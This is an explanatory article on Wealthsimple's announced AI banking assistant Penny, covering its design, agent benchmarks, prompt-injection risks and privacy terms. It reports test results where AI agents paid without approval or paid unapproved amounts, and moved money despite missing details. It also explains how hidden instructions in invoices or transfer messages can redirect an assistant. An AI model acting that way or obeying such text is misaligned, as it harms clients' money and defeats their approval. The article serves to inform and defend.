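# Penny, Wealthsimple's AI assistant for banking and trading

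## What Wealthsimple announced in November 2026

The Canadian financial company Wealthsimple announced Penny, an AI assistant for everyday banking and investing, on 5 November 2026. In Wealthsimple's app, clients can ask Penny about their finances or ask it to prepare payments, transfers or trades, which go through only after they approve them. AI assistants of this sort run on language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

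### The company

A group of financial experts and technology entrepreneurs founded Toronto-based Wealthsimple in 2014. It started as a robo-adviser, using software to pick and maintain an investment portfolio for each client. Wealthsimple now describes its business as chequing and spending, managed investing, self-directed trading and tax filing. The company chooses the investments in a managed account, while clients with a self-directed account choose every trade themselves and get no personal recommendations from the broker.

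Wealthsimple's move into everyday banking is recent. iPhone in Canada's *Wealthsimple Hits $155 Billion as Chequing Accounts Surge Past Investing in Q2* (2026) reports that clients opened more chequing accounts than investment accounts for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. This matters for Penny because an assistant that prepares e-Transfers and invoice payments is of little use to someone who has only a retirement portfolio with Wealthsimple and pays bills from an account elsewhere.

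Wealthsimple's standard description of itself does not use the word "bank", and when Wealthsimple (2026) introduced business chequing accounts in May, it advertised their interest as something most big banks do not pay. In Canada, a company without a bank charter can offer an account that works much like a bank's by placing clients' money with deposit-taking institutions. Wealthsimple's general descriptions of itself do not make clear which legal entity is responsible for each account or where the deposits are held, so a client who wants to know how deposit insurance applies has to read the agreement for the particular account.

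Wealthsimple reported 3.8 million clients in its results for the third quarter of 2026, while its newsroom and much of the press give a figure of more than four million Canadians. The difference probably comes from tax filing, because the company's count for the previous quarter, 3.6 million, left out people who use its tax software. The smaller number is likely a better guide to Penny's potential users, since a person who only files a tax return with Wealthsimple has no money in the app to move.

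Those clients held $169.2 billion at Wealthsimple (all sums are in Canadian dollars), up from $124.8 billion at the end of March. This figure covers assets under administration, meaning money and securities that clients own and the company looks after. The average is roughly $44,500 per client, but balances vary widely, from large portfolios to nearly empty chequing accounts.

Nine days before the event, the company announced that it had raised $425 million at a valuation of $13.8 billion. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led the round. Brownell (2026), in *Wealthsimple just raised $425M as its valuation hits $13.8B*, reported that the valuation was 38 per cent higher than a year earlier and that every investor in the round already held shares. Of the total, $300 million is new money for the company, and up to $125 million goes to employees and existing shareholders who sell some of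 their stock. Wealthsimple was already profitable, and its chief executive, Michael Katchen, told Brownell that the funds would go to new products and to the capital that regulators require the company to hold. He also promised new AI features "in pretty short order". These details do not show how much Wealthsimple is spending on Penny.

### What Penny is supposed to do

Wealthsimple announced Penny at its fourth Wealthsimple Presents showcase, held at Massey Hall in Toronto. It had advertised "a new way to talk to your money" on its event page. More than 320,000 people registered for the livestream of the previous showcase, in Calgary in May. Penny was the main item among twelve releases, and most of the others were trading tools, cards and payment features.

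Penny can prepare e-Transfers, wire transfers and stock trades, according to *Wealthsimple launches AI assistant as Canada’s big banks block third-party agents* (Chouiekh, 2026). An e-Transfer sends money between Canadian accounts through Interac's service, and the sender needs only the recipient's email address or phone number. A wire transfer sends money from one institution to another using full account details, and people mostly use it for larger sums.

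The Canadian Press' *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades* (2026) reports that Penny also flags duplicate credit card charges, manages expenses, pays invoices and helps self-directed investors buy or sell shares, exchange-traded funds and other assets. According to the same report, Wealthsimple says Penny will not move money, place a trade or complete any other task unless the client confirms it, so paying an invoice must mean filling in the payment and leaving it for the client to send. In an interview for TechNX's *Wealthsimple introduces AI-powered financial assistant Penny*, Jordan Deutsch, a director of software development at Wealthsimple, said Penny can also track spending habits, find possible savings and set up recurring payments.

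Other questions concern planning, and nearly every report uses the RRSP as its example. A Registered Retirement Savings Plan is a Canadian account whose contributions are tax-deductible up to a personal limit. The limit depends on the person's earned income and unused room from earlier years, so the answer to "how much should I put in?" differs for each client. The question is also hard for an assistant inside one company's app, because contributions to an RRSP at another institution use up the same room. An assistant that did not know about them would give too high a figure.

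Wealthsimple offered its clients AI assistance before Penny. A help page describes Willow, an AI assistant that guides people through transferring funds, follows up on pending account openings and answers common questions. The page warns that Willow cannot give detailed financial advice. In September, Wealthsimple's *AI Disclosure* (2026), the terms that cover its AI features, already mentioned chat assistants that help with "certain transactions". Some of Penny's spending functions also resemble Spend Insights, a feature in the app since May that sorts a client's card and chequing transactions into categories and points out subscriptions the client no longer uses. Penny seems to be new in its range, as a single assistant that draws on a client's information across the app and can get a payment or a trade ready to send.

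### Assistant and agent

Some coverage, including TechNX's, calls Penny an AI agent, but "agent" and "assistant" mean different things. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a series of actions itself, often on websites and in its user's accounts. Chouiekh's example is Muse, Meta's agent. To have such an agent pay a bill, a person may have to give it a banking password, which it uses to log in and work through the bank's pages as the customer would.

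Penny, by contrast, stays inside Wealthsimple's own platform, with no access to the open internet, so it doesn't need anyone's password. It also stops before the last step. "We're not talking about autonomous action," Deutsch told Chouiekh.

An assistant differs from an agent in what it is permitted to do. The same language model can be an assistant in one product and an agent in another, depending on what the product's makers connect it to and where they make it stop. The line is not always sharp in practice, since even preparing an e-Transfer requires software to find the right contact, choose the account to draw on and enter the amount. Penny is an assistant because none of these actions moves money, and the client takes the one that does.

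### What "launched" meant

On 5 November, The Canadian Press wrote that Wealthsimple "is launching" Penny, and Chouiekh used the same phrase. A client who read either report could reasonably have expected to find Penny in the app that afternoon.

Other reports from the same day show that this would have been too early. In *Wealthsimple unveils AI assistant and major product expansion in latest showcase*, Scott (2026) reported that Penny would be broadly available in late 2026 or early 2027. The article, for the technology news site BetaKit, draws on interviews with two Wealthsimple executives. Blake (2026), in *Wealthsimple Unveils Penny AI, 12 New Features*, sorted all twelve releases by date. Four were available at once, including instant transfers of up to $100,000 between Wealthsimple clients, and seven had a date between late November and early 2027. Penny was the only one listed under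 "Timing not yet announced". Wealthsimple (2026) was more careful in its own press release, whose heading, "Announces AI Assistant, Penny", did not claim that clients could already use it.

The two versions of the timetable are compatible. "Late 2026 or early 2027" is a window of some months, so a writer could fairly say that there was no release date. The word "broadly" may also mean that a smaller group of clients will get Penny first, as often happens with new software, although that is an inference from one adverb. On this evidence, Wealthsimple announced Penny on 5 November and planned to release it to clients generally some weeks or months later. No news of a general release appears to have followed by early December 2026, which is still within the window. Descriptions of what Penny does, including those in the press, therefore rest on what the company has said and shown rather than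 on ordinary clients' experience.

In early 2027, close to Penny's release date, Wealthsimple also plans to release a rebuilt version of its iPhone and Android app and let clients connect ChatGPT and Claude to their accounts. Because Penny is part of the app, the company may want to release it with the new version, but it could equally arrive earlier in the old one. RRSP season is another reason not to delay Penny for long. Canadians can deduct RRSP contributions made in the first 60 days of a year from the previous year's income, so January and February are when many of them ask the question that Wealthsimple uses to advertise Penny. Wealthsimple (2026) called the first quarter of 2026 its highest-growth RRSP season ever.

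### Why Wealthsimple says it built Penny

One of the company's reasons is that Canadians feel they are losing control of their money. It bases this on a survey of more than 1,600 Canadians that it commissioned from the polling firm Angus Reid. Vriti Panwar, a financial adviser at Wealthsimple, told TechNX that 39 per cent of respondents, and 46 per cent of millennials, said they had less control over their money than a year earlier.

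The number is plausible. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points, and a poll's result is not wrong just because a company paid for it. But the poll is not evidence that an AI assistant would make people less uneasy about their finances. Panwar attributed the loss of control to the cost of living, with rent and groceries leaving little of a paycheque to plan with. An assistant can show clients where their money went, and may find a forgotten subscription or a double charge, but it cannot lower their rent. The poll shows that many people are uneasy about their finances, which makes them a market for almost any financial product. Wealthsimple had used a survey in much the same way in May, when it introduced tools for household finances alongside its finding that money had caused tension for 87 per cent of couples with children among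 the clients it polled.

A second reason concerns timing. Roughly a week before the event, most of Canada's major banks had moved to keep outside AI agents out of their customers' accounts. Deutsch responded that Canadians already use such agents and that Wealthsimple wanted to give them a safe way to do so for financial transactions. This makes sense, because a client who can get help inside the app has less reason to give a password to an outside program. The position is also convenient for a company trying to win customers from those same banks. Wealthsimple has other rivals too. Brownell mentions Tangerine, Scotiabank's digital bank, which is remaking itself as a lender with AI at its centre.

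The simplest reason, that Penny saves people work, fits the product best. Deutsch told The Canadian Press that much of the friction in handling money comes from preparing a transaction, such as setting up the contact and entering the right amount. Sam Newman-Bremang, who heads AI products at Wealthsimple, made a similar point to BetaKit about removing the overhead of doing things with your money.

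How much time Penny can save depends on the task. According to Blake, on the day Wealthsimple announced Penny, it also cut a trade in its mobile app from eight steps to two, and from 21 seconds to four. An investor who already knows what to buy could well need more than four seconds to describe the order to an assistant and check the result. Penny should save more time on paying an invoice, which otherwise requires someone to copy the payee, the amount and the due date from a document into a form. The saving should be larger still when a request begins with a question because the client does not yet know the amount and would otherwise have to work it out from several accounts.

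## How a request becomes a prepared transaction

A prepared transaction is a payment, transfer or trade that has every detail filled in but has not been sent. Wealthsimple has not explained how Penny turns a client's request into one. But most assistants of this kind work in much the same way, and engineers elsewhere have often described the method, so Penny's main steps are fairly easy to guess.

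### From a sentence to a filled-in form

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up a balance or move money on its own. Developers therefore give it a list of functions, often called tools, each with a name, a short description and inputs to fill in. In a banking app, one function might search the client's contacts, another might return account balances, and a third might prepare an e-Transfer. To use a function, the model outputs its name and a value for each input. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from. This repeats until there is something to show the client or a question to ask them.

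*The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), written for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that studies financial technology, describes such systems. Its sample design combines a language model with a calculator, a document search, the company's databases and connections to outside data.

For a payment, the steps usually run in this order. The model interprets the request, and software fetches the account data. The model then chooses a function and proposes values for its inputs. Conventional code checks those values against the balance, the sending limits and the client's list of payees, and the app shows the client the result.

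Some bank assistants leave customers to prepare the transaction themselves. When a customer asks Clari, the virtual assistant in TD's app, about sending an e-Transfer, Clari gives instructions and a link to the Send Money screen, where the customer fills in the form.

### Why conventional code does the checking

A language model samples its output from a range of probable words, so, as Quick and colleagues note, the same request can produce different results. This does little harm in conversation, but it makes a model a poor way to enforce a spending limit. If a model respected the limit 99.9 per cent of the time, and a million clients each made one request a month that tested it, there would be about 1,000 failures a month. Conventional code always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test a limit thoroughly and then leave it unchanged.

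Engineers at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, reached a similar view after building AI agents for their customers. According to the summary in daily.dev's *Building AI agents for 127 million customers*, one of their lessons is to put fixed business rules into the tools instead of relying on the model to work them out.

The model is still better than conventional code at reading the request, because nobody could write rules for all the ways people ask to split a bill. It makes sense for the model to propose the values and for conventional code to check them, then make the payment once the client has approved. But code can check only what someone has written a rule for, so it can confirm that $920 is less than the balance but not that it is the amount the client meant.

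### An illustration: Maya's half of the rent

In this invented example, a client types "send Maya her half of the $1,840 rent".

The sentence can mean two things. Here, the client and Maya own a flat together and the tenant pays the client, so Maya is owed half and the assistant should prepare a payment. But a roommate who has paid the whole rent and wants Maya's share back might type almost the same words, and in that case the assistant should prepare a request for money. A client who sends $920 instead of receiving it ends up with $1,840 less than they intended.

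Next, a function searches the client's contacts for "Maya" and returns a name with an email address or phone number. If there are two Mayas, the model may choose the one the client paid most recently. Both are known payees, so a check on the payee would not catch a wrong choice. Showing both and asking the client which one to pay is safer.

The calculation is $1,840 ÷ 2 = $920. Current models rarely get such simple arithmetic wrong, and a calculator function prevents the remaining errors. The inputs are more likely to be wrong. If the two owners had agreed to take a $150 plumber's bill out of the rent first, Maya's half would be $845, and Penny couldn't tell that from the message.

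The assistant also has to choose how to send the money and from which account. An e-Transfer would work for $920, since Wealthsimple says many e-Transfers are capped at around $3,000. If Maya is also a client, the company's own instant transfer is another option. The obvious account to use is the client's chequing account. Paying from a joint account the client holds with Maya would use some of her own money.

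Then code checks the balance. Suppose the account shows $1,050 but a $200 card purchase is still pending. Only $850 is available, which is $70 less than the payment, but a check against the $1,050 would let the payment through. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a test of AI agents on simulated banking work, makes the same point: a balance alone does not establish that the money is free for a particular use. The code should also repeat the check when the client sends the payment, because money may have left the account in the meantime.

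If the account holds enough money, the app can show the prepared transaction, with Maya's full name and address, the amount of $920.00, the chequing account and the date. At this step, what the model writes in the chat might not match what the software has stored. The model might write $920 while the amount field holds $1,840, or write that the money has been sent when it hasn't. An app can avoid the first problem by building the approval screen from the stored values, not the model's wording.

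Code can therefore catch the shortfall and guard against the mismatch. The other errors produce a valid payment to a real person for an amount the client can afford, so only the assistant asking a question or the client checking carefully would stop them.

### Spotting a duplicate charge

The software flags duplicate credit card charges without a request from the client, by checking the list of transactions for something the client may have missed.

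People often buy the same thing twice, such as a coffee or a bus fare, so a simple rule that flags any two charges on the same card, from the same merchant, for the same amount, within a day would flag legitimate purchases. A single purchase can also show up twice for a few days, first as a pending authorization and then as the final charge.

A second charge eight seconds after the first is more suspicious than one after three hours, unless the merchant is a vending machine. The client's history also matters, since someone who buys two coffees every weekday has probably done so again. A language model could help read garbled merchant names, but conventional code should do the comparison.

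Even a fairly good detector will raise many false alarms if true duplicates are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 pairs that are not duplicates for every true duplicate, and the software flags 90 per cent of the duplicates and 10 per cent of the other pairs. For every 100 true duplicates, it would raise 90 correct flags and 200 false ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. Clients could tolerate that if each flag were a question they could dismiss with a tap, but it would be a nuisance if the assistant prepared a dispute with the merchant each time. Wealthsimple has said that Penny will flag duplicates, but not how it finds them or what it offers to do next.

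### What Wealthsimple has disclosed about Penny's construction

Deutsch told The Canadian Press that Wealthsimple keeps Penny off the internet to avoid exposing it to outside data, over which the company has less control. The press release does not name a language model or supplier, or list the functions Penny can call. It also gives no test results, such as an error rate, the number of trial users, or an account of attempts to break the system.

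It is unclear whether Penny uses another company's model. In its AI Disclosure, which does not mention Penny by name, Wealthsimple tells clients that outside AI providers may process their data. In the press release, it says client information "never leaves the platform". Both statements could be true of Penny if a supplier's model ran on servers that Wealthsimple controls. Penny may also work differently from the older chat assistants. Wealthsimple also warns in the disclosure that the AI services can misunderstand context and produce inaccurate calculations, and it tells clients to verify every figure independently. If those terms come to cover Penny, then taken literally they would require the client in the example to check the calculation of half of $1,840.

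Wealthsimple first built its customer service chatbot itself from open-source software, then bought the service from a supplier called Ada, and later moved to another, Decagon. This history suggests that the company may also replace the model Penny starts with, though it offers little evidence about Penny's design. Sam Talasila, Wealthsimple's head of large language models, told Investment Executive that the chatbot could answer 60 to 70 per cent of customers' questions accurately without involving a person. That rate is useful for a help desk, where staff can take the rest, but it would be poor for choosing payees.

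Wealthsimple built a gateway between its employees and several language models. Such a gateway is meant to remove personal information before a request reaches an outside provider, as Susevski explains in *LLM Gateway for PII Detection*. ZenML's *Building Internal LLM Tools with Security and Privacy Focus* (2024) reports that more than half of employees used the company's AI tools. It also reports that Wealthsimple began hosting open-source models itself because the redaction was not always accurate and many employees needed the personal details to do their jobs.

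Penny has a similar problem, because an e-Transfer needs the kind of detail that redaction removes. Wealthsimple could let the model work with a label such as "contact 17" while conventional code keeps the email address and puts it into the form, or it could host the model in-house. The company has experience with both redaction and self-hosting but has not said whether Penny uses either.

### How well AI agents do on account tasks

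There are no published results for Penny, so the closest evidence comes from tests in which AI agents work on invented accounts. Two of these tests, both from 2026, concern banking. The 2025 results that Quick and colleagues collected are less relevant to Penny because they measure financial analysis. The best model reached 73.5 per cent accuracy on long credit agreements and 48.3 per cent on questions for entry-level analysts.

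*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer service of a financial technology company. An agent talks with a customer, played by another language model, who wants to replace a card, dispute a charge or open an account. The agent has to find the company's rules in a collection of 698 documents and then call functions that change the customer's records. The 97 tasks require 9.5 function calls on average and as many as 33. A task counts as solved only if the database ends up in the correct state. Conventional code grades all but one of the tasks, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), a later study that used the same test.

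The best agent solved 25.5 per cent of the tasks on a single try, and no agent solved more than 13.4 per cent four times in a row. Searching the documents was only part of the difficulty, because the best result was 39.7 per cent even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the right documents. Few failures came from the simulated customers, who made an error serious enough to spoil the task in only 4 of the 194 conversations that people checked.

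About 23 per cent of the failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions when a request was vague. One customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, and many agents assumed this meant credit cards. Another asked to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit. Many agents did so in that order, although the company automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is open. Both mistakes could happen in an app like Wealthsimple's, even when a request involves no difficult calculation.

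These models, among them GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, are now about a year old. Rupawalla tested newer ones in October 2026, on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half the tasks, the model received all its instructions at once. In the other half, a simulated bank employee supplied information, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions along the way. Each model tried every task eight times, for 1,600 attempts in all.

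| Model | Single assignment: full success | All eight tries succeeded | With an employee: full success | All eight tries succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 8 of 25 tasks | 42.5% | 5 of 25 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 6 of 25 tasks | 44.0% | 2 of 25 tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 1 of 25 tasks |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 1 of 25 tasks | 36.5% | 0 of 25 tasks |

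The columns on repeated success matter more for a payment assistant than the average does, because a client who pays rent every month needs it to work every month. Rupawalla measures repeated success as how often *k* attempts at the same task would all succeed. If a model solved a task *c* times out of eight, the figure is the number of ways to choose *k* of its successes divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of its eight attempts. A model with six successes out of eight has a success rate of 75 per cent, but its figure for four attempts is 15/70, or 21 per cent.

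The models also differ in consistency, which the averages don't show. Sol succeeded four times in a row 36 per cent of the time on single-assignment tasks. If it had had the same 55 per cent chance on every task, that figure would have been about 9 per cent, so its failures must cluster on certain tasks while it does others dependably. Grok was far less consistent on the tasks with an employee, solving 22 of the 25 at least once but none of them every time. A company with a model like Sol could limit its assistant to the dependable tasks, but it would have trouble finding any for a model as uneven as Grok was here.

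Some of the errors resemble the examples above. In one task, the models deducted fees from a customer's refund and then collected the same fees again in 27 of 32 attempts. All four models made this error. In another task, the agents had to divide $40,000 in cash among three partners. Gemini got the shares wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, but the total was always right, so checking it would not have caught the error. A third task didn't specify how much of a customer's money to keep for payroll. In one attempt, Grok asked and learned that the amount was $6,000. In another, it noted that the amount was missing but still moved the whole $10,105.91 into the operating account.

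Rupawalla also looked at nine tasks in which a payment needed approval. Gemini, Sol and Opus paid without approval, or paid an amount other than the approved one, in 41 of the 188 attempts in which they made a payment. Grok did neither. The software evidently let the agents pay without permission, so the only safeguard was their obedience to an instruction. Deutsch told The Canadian Press that sending money is "an action that the user alone can take". If Penny's code enforces this, the model has no function that sends money, so it cannot pay before the user approves, however badly it performs.

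The kinds of error apply to Penny better than the percentages do, and none of the percentages is a forecast for it. In Bank-World the agents did the work of bank employees, such as paying off loans and releasing collateral, which is much harder than preparing an e-Transfer. Language models also helped to write the tasks, play the employee and grade the results, and some of them were the same models being tested.

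Requests with more steps are also more likely to go wrong. If each step independently succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a four-step request succeeds 92 per cent of the time and a ten-step request 82 per cent. The rent payment takes only a few steps, but Wealthsimple's favourite example, "max out my RRSP by March", takes many. According to the Wealthsimple press release, Penny will check the client's linked accounts at other institutions, set up recurring investments and adapt the plan if the client's situation changes. A client can easily spot a wrong rent payment, but probably wouldn't notice that a contribution plan started from the wrong limit.

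### Whether assistants make clients more satisfied

There is some evidence that investors who use assistants are happier with their apps. J.D. Power's *Advanced Wealth Management Apps and Websites Continue to Score Points with Customers* (2025) reports a survey of 4,686 Canadian investors from June to August 2025. Respondents rated their firm's app and website, and J.D. Power, a consumer research company, turned the ratings into a score out of 1,000. Among investors with an adviser, those who used their firm's virtual assistant gave an average score of 696, 54 points higher than the average among clients of firms without one. Among self-directed investors, the difference was 29 points.

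The comparison cannot support J.D. Power's heading, "Virtual assistants drive customer satisfaction". It compares clients who chose to use an assistant at some firms with all clients at other firms. A firm that can afford to build an assistant has probably also spent money on the rest of its app. Clients who already like the app may also be more likely to try the assistant. Either could produce a gap in satisfaction even if the assistant made no difference.

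Differences between firms are big enough to matter. Before Penny existed, Wealthsimple ranked first among self-directed investors with 709 points, 44 ahead of the runner-up, CIBC Investor's Edge. That lead is larger than the 29-point gap.

Comparing users of the assistant with clients of the same firm who had it but didn't use it would help a little, since everyone would be rating the same app. But the result would still combine the assistant's effect with differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. If Wealthsimple releases Penny in stages, a better test would be to choose the first clients at random and compare their satisfaction with that of clients still waiting. The assistants in the 2025 survey could also do less than Penny is supposed to. J.D. Power found that even the most sophisticated ones handled routine requests well but did not make suggestions of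 their own, and usually passed advanced requests on to a person.

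## What the assistant can see, and how it could be misled

Penny can work only with the information that Wealthsimple gives it. The company has described what Penny can access mostly by listing what it can't do. Penny has no internet access. According to Chouiekh, it also can't enter accounts at other institutions on its own or use screen scraping, which means logging in with a customer's credentials and reading the data off the pages.

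### What the closed platform prevents, and what it costs

Because Penny can't browse the internet, strangers can't get text to it just by publishing a web page. This also removes one way for data to leak, since software that can open any web address can send information to it. But Penny can't look anything up either. If a client asks it to pay a contractor's invoice, it can't check whether the business exists or whether the payment details match those on the contractor's website. Wealthsimple can still supply outside data, such as share prices, from sources it chooses.

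Penny can't act on accounts at other institutions, so a mistake should affect mainly the money held at Wealthsimple. But this also means it can't pay a client's bill from a chequing account at TD or dispute a charge on another bank's card. Penny doesn't use screen scraping, so it has no banking passwords for a thief to steal, but it can't see accounts at institutions that offer no other connection.

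Penny will be able to see some of a client's information at other institutions, because Wealthsimple has said the assistant will check accounts that the client has linked. With the client's consent, Wealthsimple already retrieves information from banks through two outside services, Flinks and Plaid. Under Wealthsimple's *Privacy Policy*, updated in October 2026, this can include identity and transaction information from every account that the client's login can reach. Someone who links a chequing account to move in $50 may therefore be sharing credit card purchases as well. Penny would presumably read what these services have already fetched, so it could use the data without entering the account itself.

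Linking an outside account may not give Penny all the information it needs. Suppose a client has $12,000 of RRSP room and contributes $5,000 to a plan at Wealthsimple and $4,000 to one at a credit union. If Penny has data on only the first contribution, it will calculate that $7,000 of room is left, when the true figure is $3,000. A client who then contributes $7,000 exceeds the limit by $4,000. Canada taxes any excess above $2,000 at 1 per cent a month, so the mistake costs $20 a month until the client fixes it. Linking the credit union plan might not help if the link supplies only a balance, because a balance of $40,000 doesn't show how much the client contributed this year.

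Wealthsimple has not listed what data Penny will use, but it could be extensive. Deutsch told TechNX that much of an assistant's power comes from drawing insights across a client's information, which at Wealthsimple can include crypto holdings and tax returns. Revolut, a British financial company, is more specific about its own assistant, which uses spending data, plan details and the customer's registered address. For investment questions, it may also use portfolio holdings, past transactions and live market data.

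Some of the information also belongs to other people. When an account becomes joint, Wealthsimple may show both holders its earlier history. Few people would scroll through a partner's old transactions, but an assistant could find a specific payment from years ago in seconds. Clients who share a household view can hide individual accounts, and Penny's answers would need to respect those settings.

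### Text written by outsiders

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads, meant to make it follow instructions from someone other than its user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, calls this "indirect" prompt injection. OpenAI also uses "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override a developer's rules, but text from strangers is the greater risk to a client.

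The weakness arises because the developer's rules, the client's request and the contents of a document all reach the language model as text. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) points out that developers originally designed these models to predict the next token (a word or part of one), not to tell a trusted instruction from anything else. Training can teach a model to ignore commands in a document, but it doesn't guarantee that the model always will.

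A closed platform removes the largest source of such text, the web, but some still gets in. People who send an e-Transfer can attach a message, merchants choose the name that appears beside a card purchase, and linked accounts bring in transaction descriptions from other banks. If Penny is going to pay invoices, as The Canadian Press reports, some part of the system has to read documents that outsiders wrote. This reasoning applies to any assistant with functions like Penny's, and nobody appears to have reported a flaw in Penny itself.

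Some of these sources are riskier than others. A merchant name has room for only a few dozen characters, and a business usually has to pass a payment company's checks before it can accept cards. An e-Transfer message can be longer, and almost anyone who knows the client's email address can send one. An invoice can run to several pages, so it probably deserves the most suspicion, although the client has often seen it first.

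If an assistant only prepares transactions, a successful attack could change a detail such as the payee, but the client has a chance to notice before approving the transaction. An attack could also distort an answer, for example by leaving a charge out of a list of duplicates. This may be harder to catch because answers don't go through an approval step.

Resistance to prompt injection does not protect against ordinary invoice fraud, because a forged invoice need not contain any instructions to the model. The model can read the invoice correctly and still prepare a payment to a criminal.

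### How often current models resist

AI companies now publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed, and the rates have fallen quickly. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a language model that attacks them automatically. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks, which means 0.21 per cent succeeded.

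OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, and a model may do better against the kind of attacker it trained with than against a new one. A test by the security company Gray Swan is therefore a useful check. It uses 1,810 attacks chosen from rounds of Gray Swan's IPI Arena in early 2026. While the model is writing code, operating a computer or calling functions, hidden instructions try to get it to do things like steal data or make an unauthorized payment. The result is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts works.

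| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports results published by Anthropic. Each company reported on its own models, possibly with different safeguards switched on, so small differences in the table don't mean much.

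An attack is more likely to succeed at least once in 15 attempts than in a single attempt. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵, and Astra's 8.5 per cent would imply a *p* of about 0.6 per cent. Some attacks are surely much more effective than others, so the true average for a single attempt would be higher. Even 0.6 per cent is nearly three times the rate in OpenAI's own test.

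Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent, and no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That is a very good result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out rare failures. If they were a random sample of attacks, a true failure rate of 2.3 per cent would still produce no failures about one time in twenty. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

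Newer models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker blocking of prompt injection among the ways Mythos 5 got worse. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that resistance improved again in the next version. A company should therefore repeat its security tests whenever it replaces the model behind its assistant, even if the new model is better at everything else.

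None of these percentages was measured on Penny, which should encounter far less hostile text than a browser agent does. TechRepublic explains that OpenAI's rates measure how often attempts succeed in a test, not the probability of a breach in a real product. But if someone tried an attack on 10,000 clients and the model were the only defence, even a success rate of 0.21 per cent would mean 21 successful attacks.

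### Defences outside the model

Since no model resists every attack, developers try to limit what a misled model can do. One method is to keep outside text away from the part of the system that acts. To pay an invoice, for example, one model that can't call any functions could read the document and fill in a payee, an amount and a due date. Conventional code would check that the amount is a number and the date is a date, then pass only those three fields to the model that prepares the payment, which would never see the rest of the invoice. Numbers leave no room for instructions, but the payee's name is free text and could contain them. The first model, if misled, could also still enter the wrong amount.

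Developers can also give the model fewer functions. If it has no function for changing a client's address, it can't change one. They can vary the list by request, so that the payment functions aren't available when a client asks about last month's groceries. Chouiekh reports that the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which regulates Canada's banks, has urged institutions to restrict AI agents' access to sensitive information. But each function the developers remove reduces what the assistant can do for the client.

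Fixed rules in conventional code can stop some bad transactions that get past the model. Code can require an extra check for a first payment to a new payee, or refuse an amount above a limit, and the wording of an invoice can't override these rules. Writing the same rules into the model's instructions gives weaker protection. OpenAI tested the effect of instructions in simulated workplaces designed to lead models into mistakes. Telling the models when to ask for the user's approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent, but Astra's only from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve (4.3 per cent without the instructions and 4.5 per cent with them).

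Wealthsimple has disclosed one such rule, that only the client can send money. It has not said how Penny separates outside text from instructions, or whether the functions Penny can use depend on the request.

### What happens to clients' information

Wealthsimple does not appear to have published terms for Penny, perhaps because Penny isn't out yet. For now, the best guides are the privacy policy and the AI Disclosure.

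The two documents don't quite fit Penny. In the disclosure, Wealthsimple tells clients that the AI services use account information "only to generate general educational content, illustrations, and projections". Using a balance and a contact's email address to prepare an e-Transfer is not one of those purposes. Wealthsimple will probably have to revise that sentence before it releases Penny.

Wealthsimple doesn't name the outside AI suppliers that may receive what clients type, but says they process the data on its behalf to generate responses, analyze content and "improve AI functionality". It requires them to protect the information and use it only for authorized purposes. Suppliers may store or process personal information in the United States or elsewhere, where courts and authorities can obtain it under local law. Whether any of this will apply to Penny depends on how the company keeps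 its promise that client information never leaves the platform.

Wealthsimple records and stores conversations with Penny and gives no fixed period for keeping them. Its policy promises to keep personal information no longer than its purposes or the law require. Canadian securities rules make investment firms keep many records for seven years, and these might include a conversation that leads to a trade. Someone who mentions a divorce while asking Penny about a joint account can't tell from the policy when Wealthsimple will delete that message.

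Wealthsimple's September disclosure allowed it to monitor conversations for "training purposes", which could mean training its staff. The October policy is clearer, with the phrase "AI training purposes", but the company doesn't explain whether this covers a supplier's models as well as its own. The privacy policy refers clients to the disclosure for their choices, but the disclosure offers no way to opt out of training and only advises them to share no more than a request needs. Clients can, however, ask Wealthsimple's support team to limit or stop contact from Willow, the older assistant.

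### What Canadian privacy law requires

The main federal privacy law is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 (PIPEDA). It requires a company to state why it collects personal information, to get meaningful consent, and to collect and keep only what it needs for those purposes. Clients have the right to see and correct their information. A company may send data to a supplier, including one abroad, but it remains responsible for the data and must ensure comparable protection, usually by contract. PIPEDA doesn't set a fixed deadline for deleting conversations.

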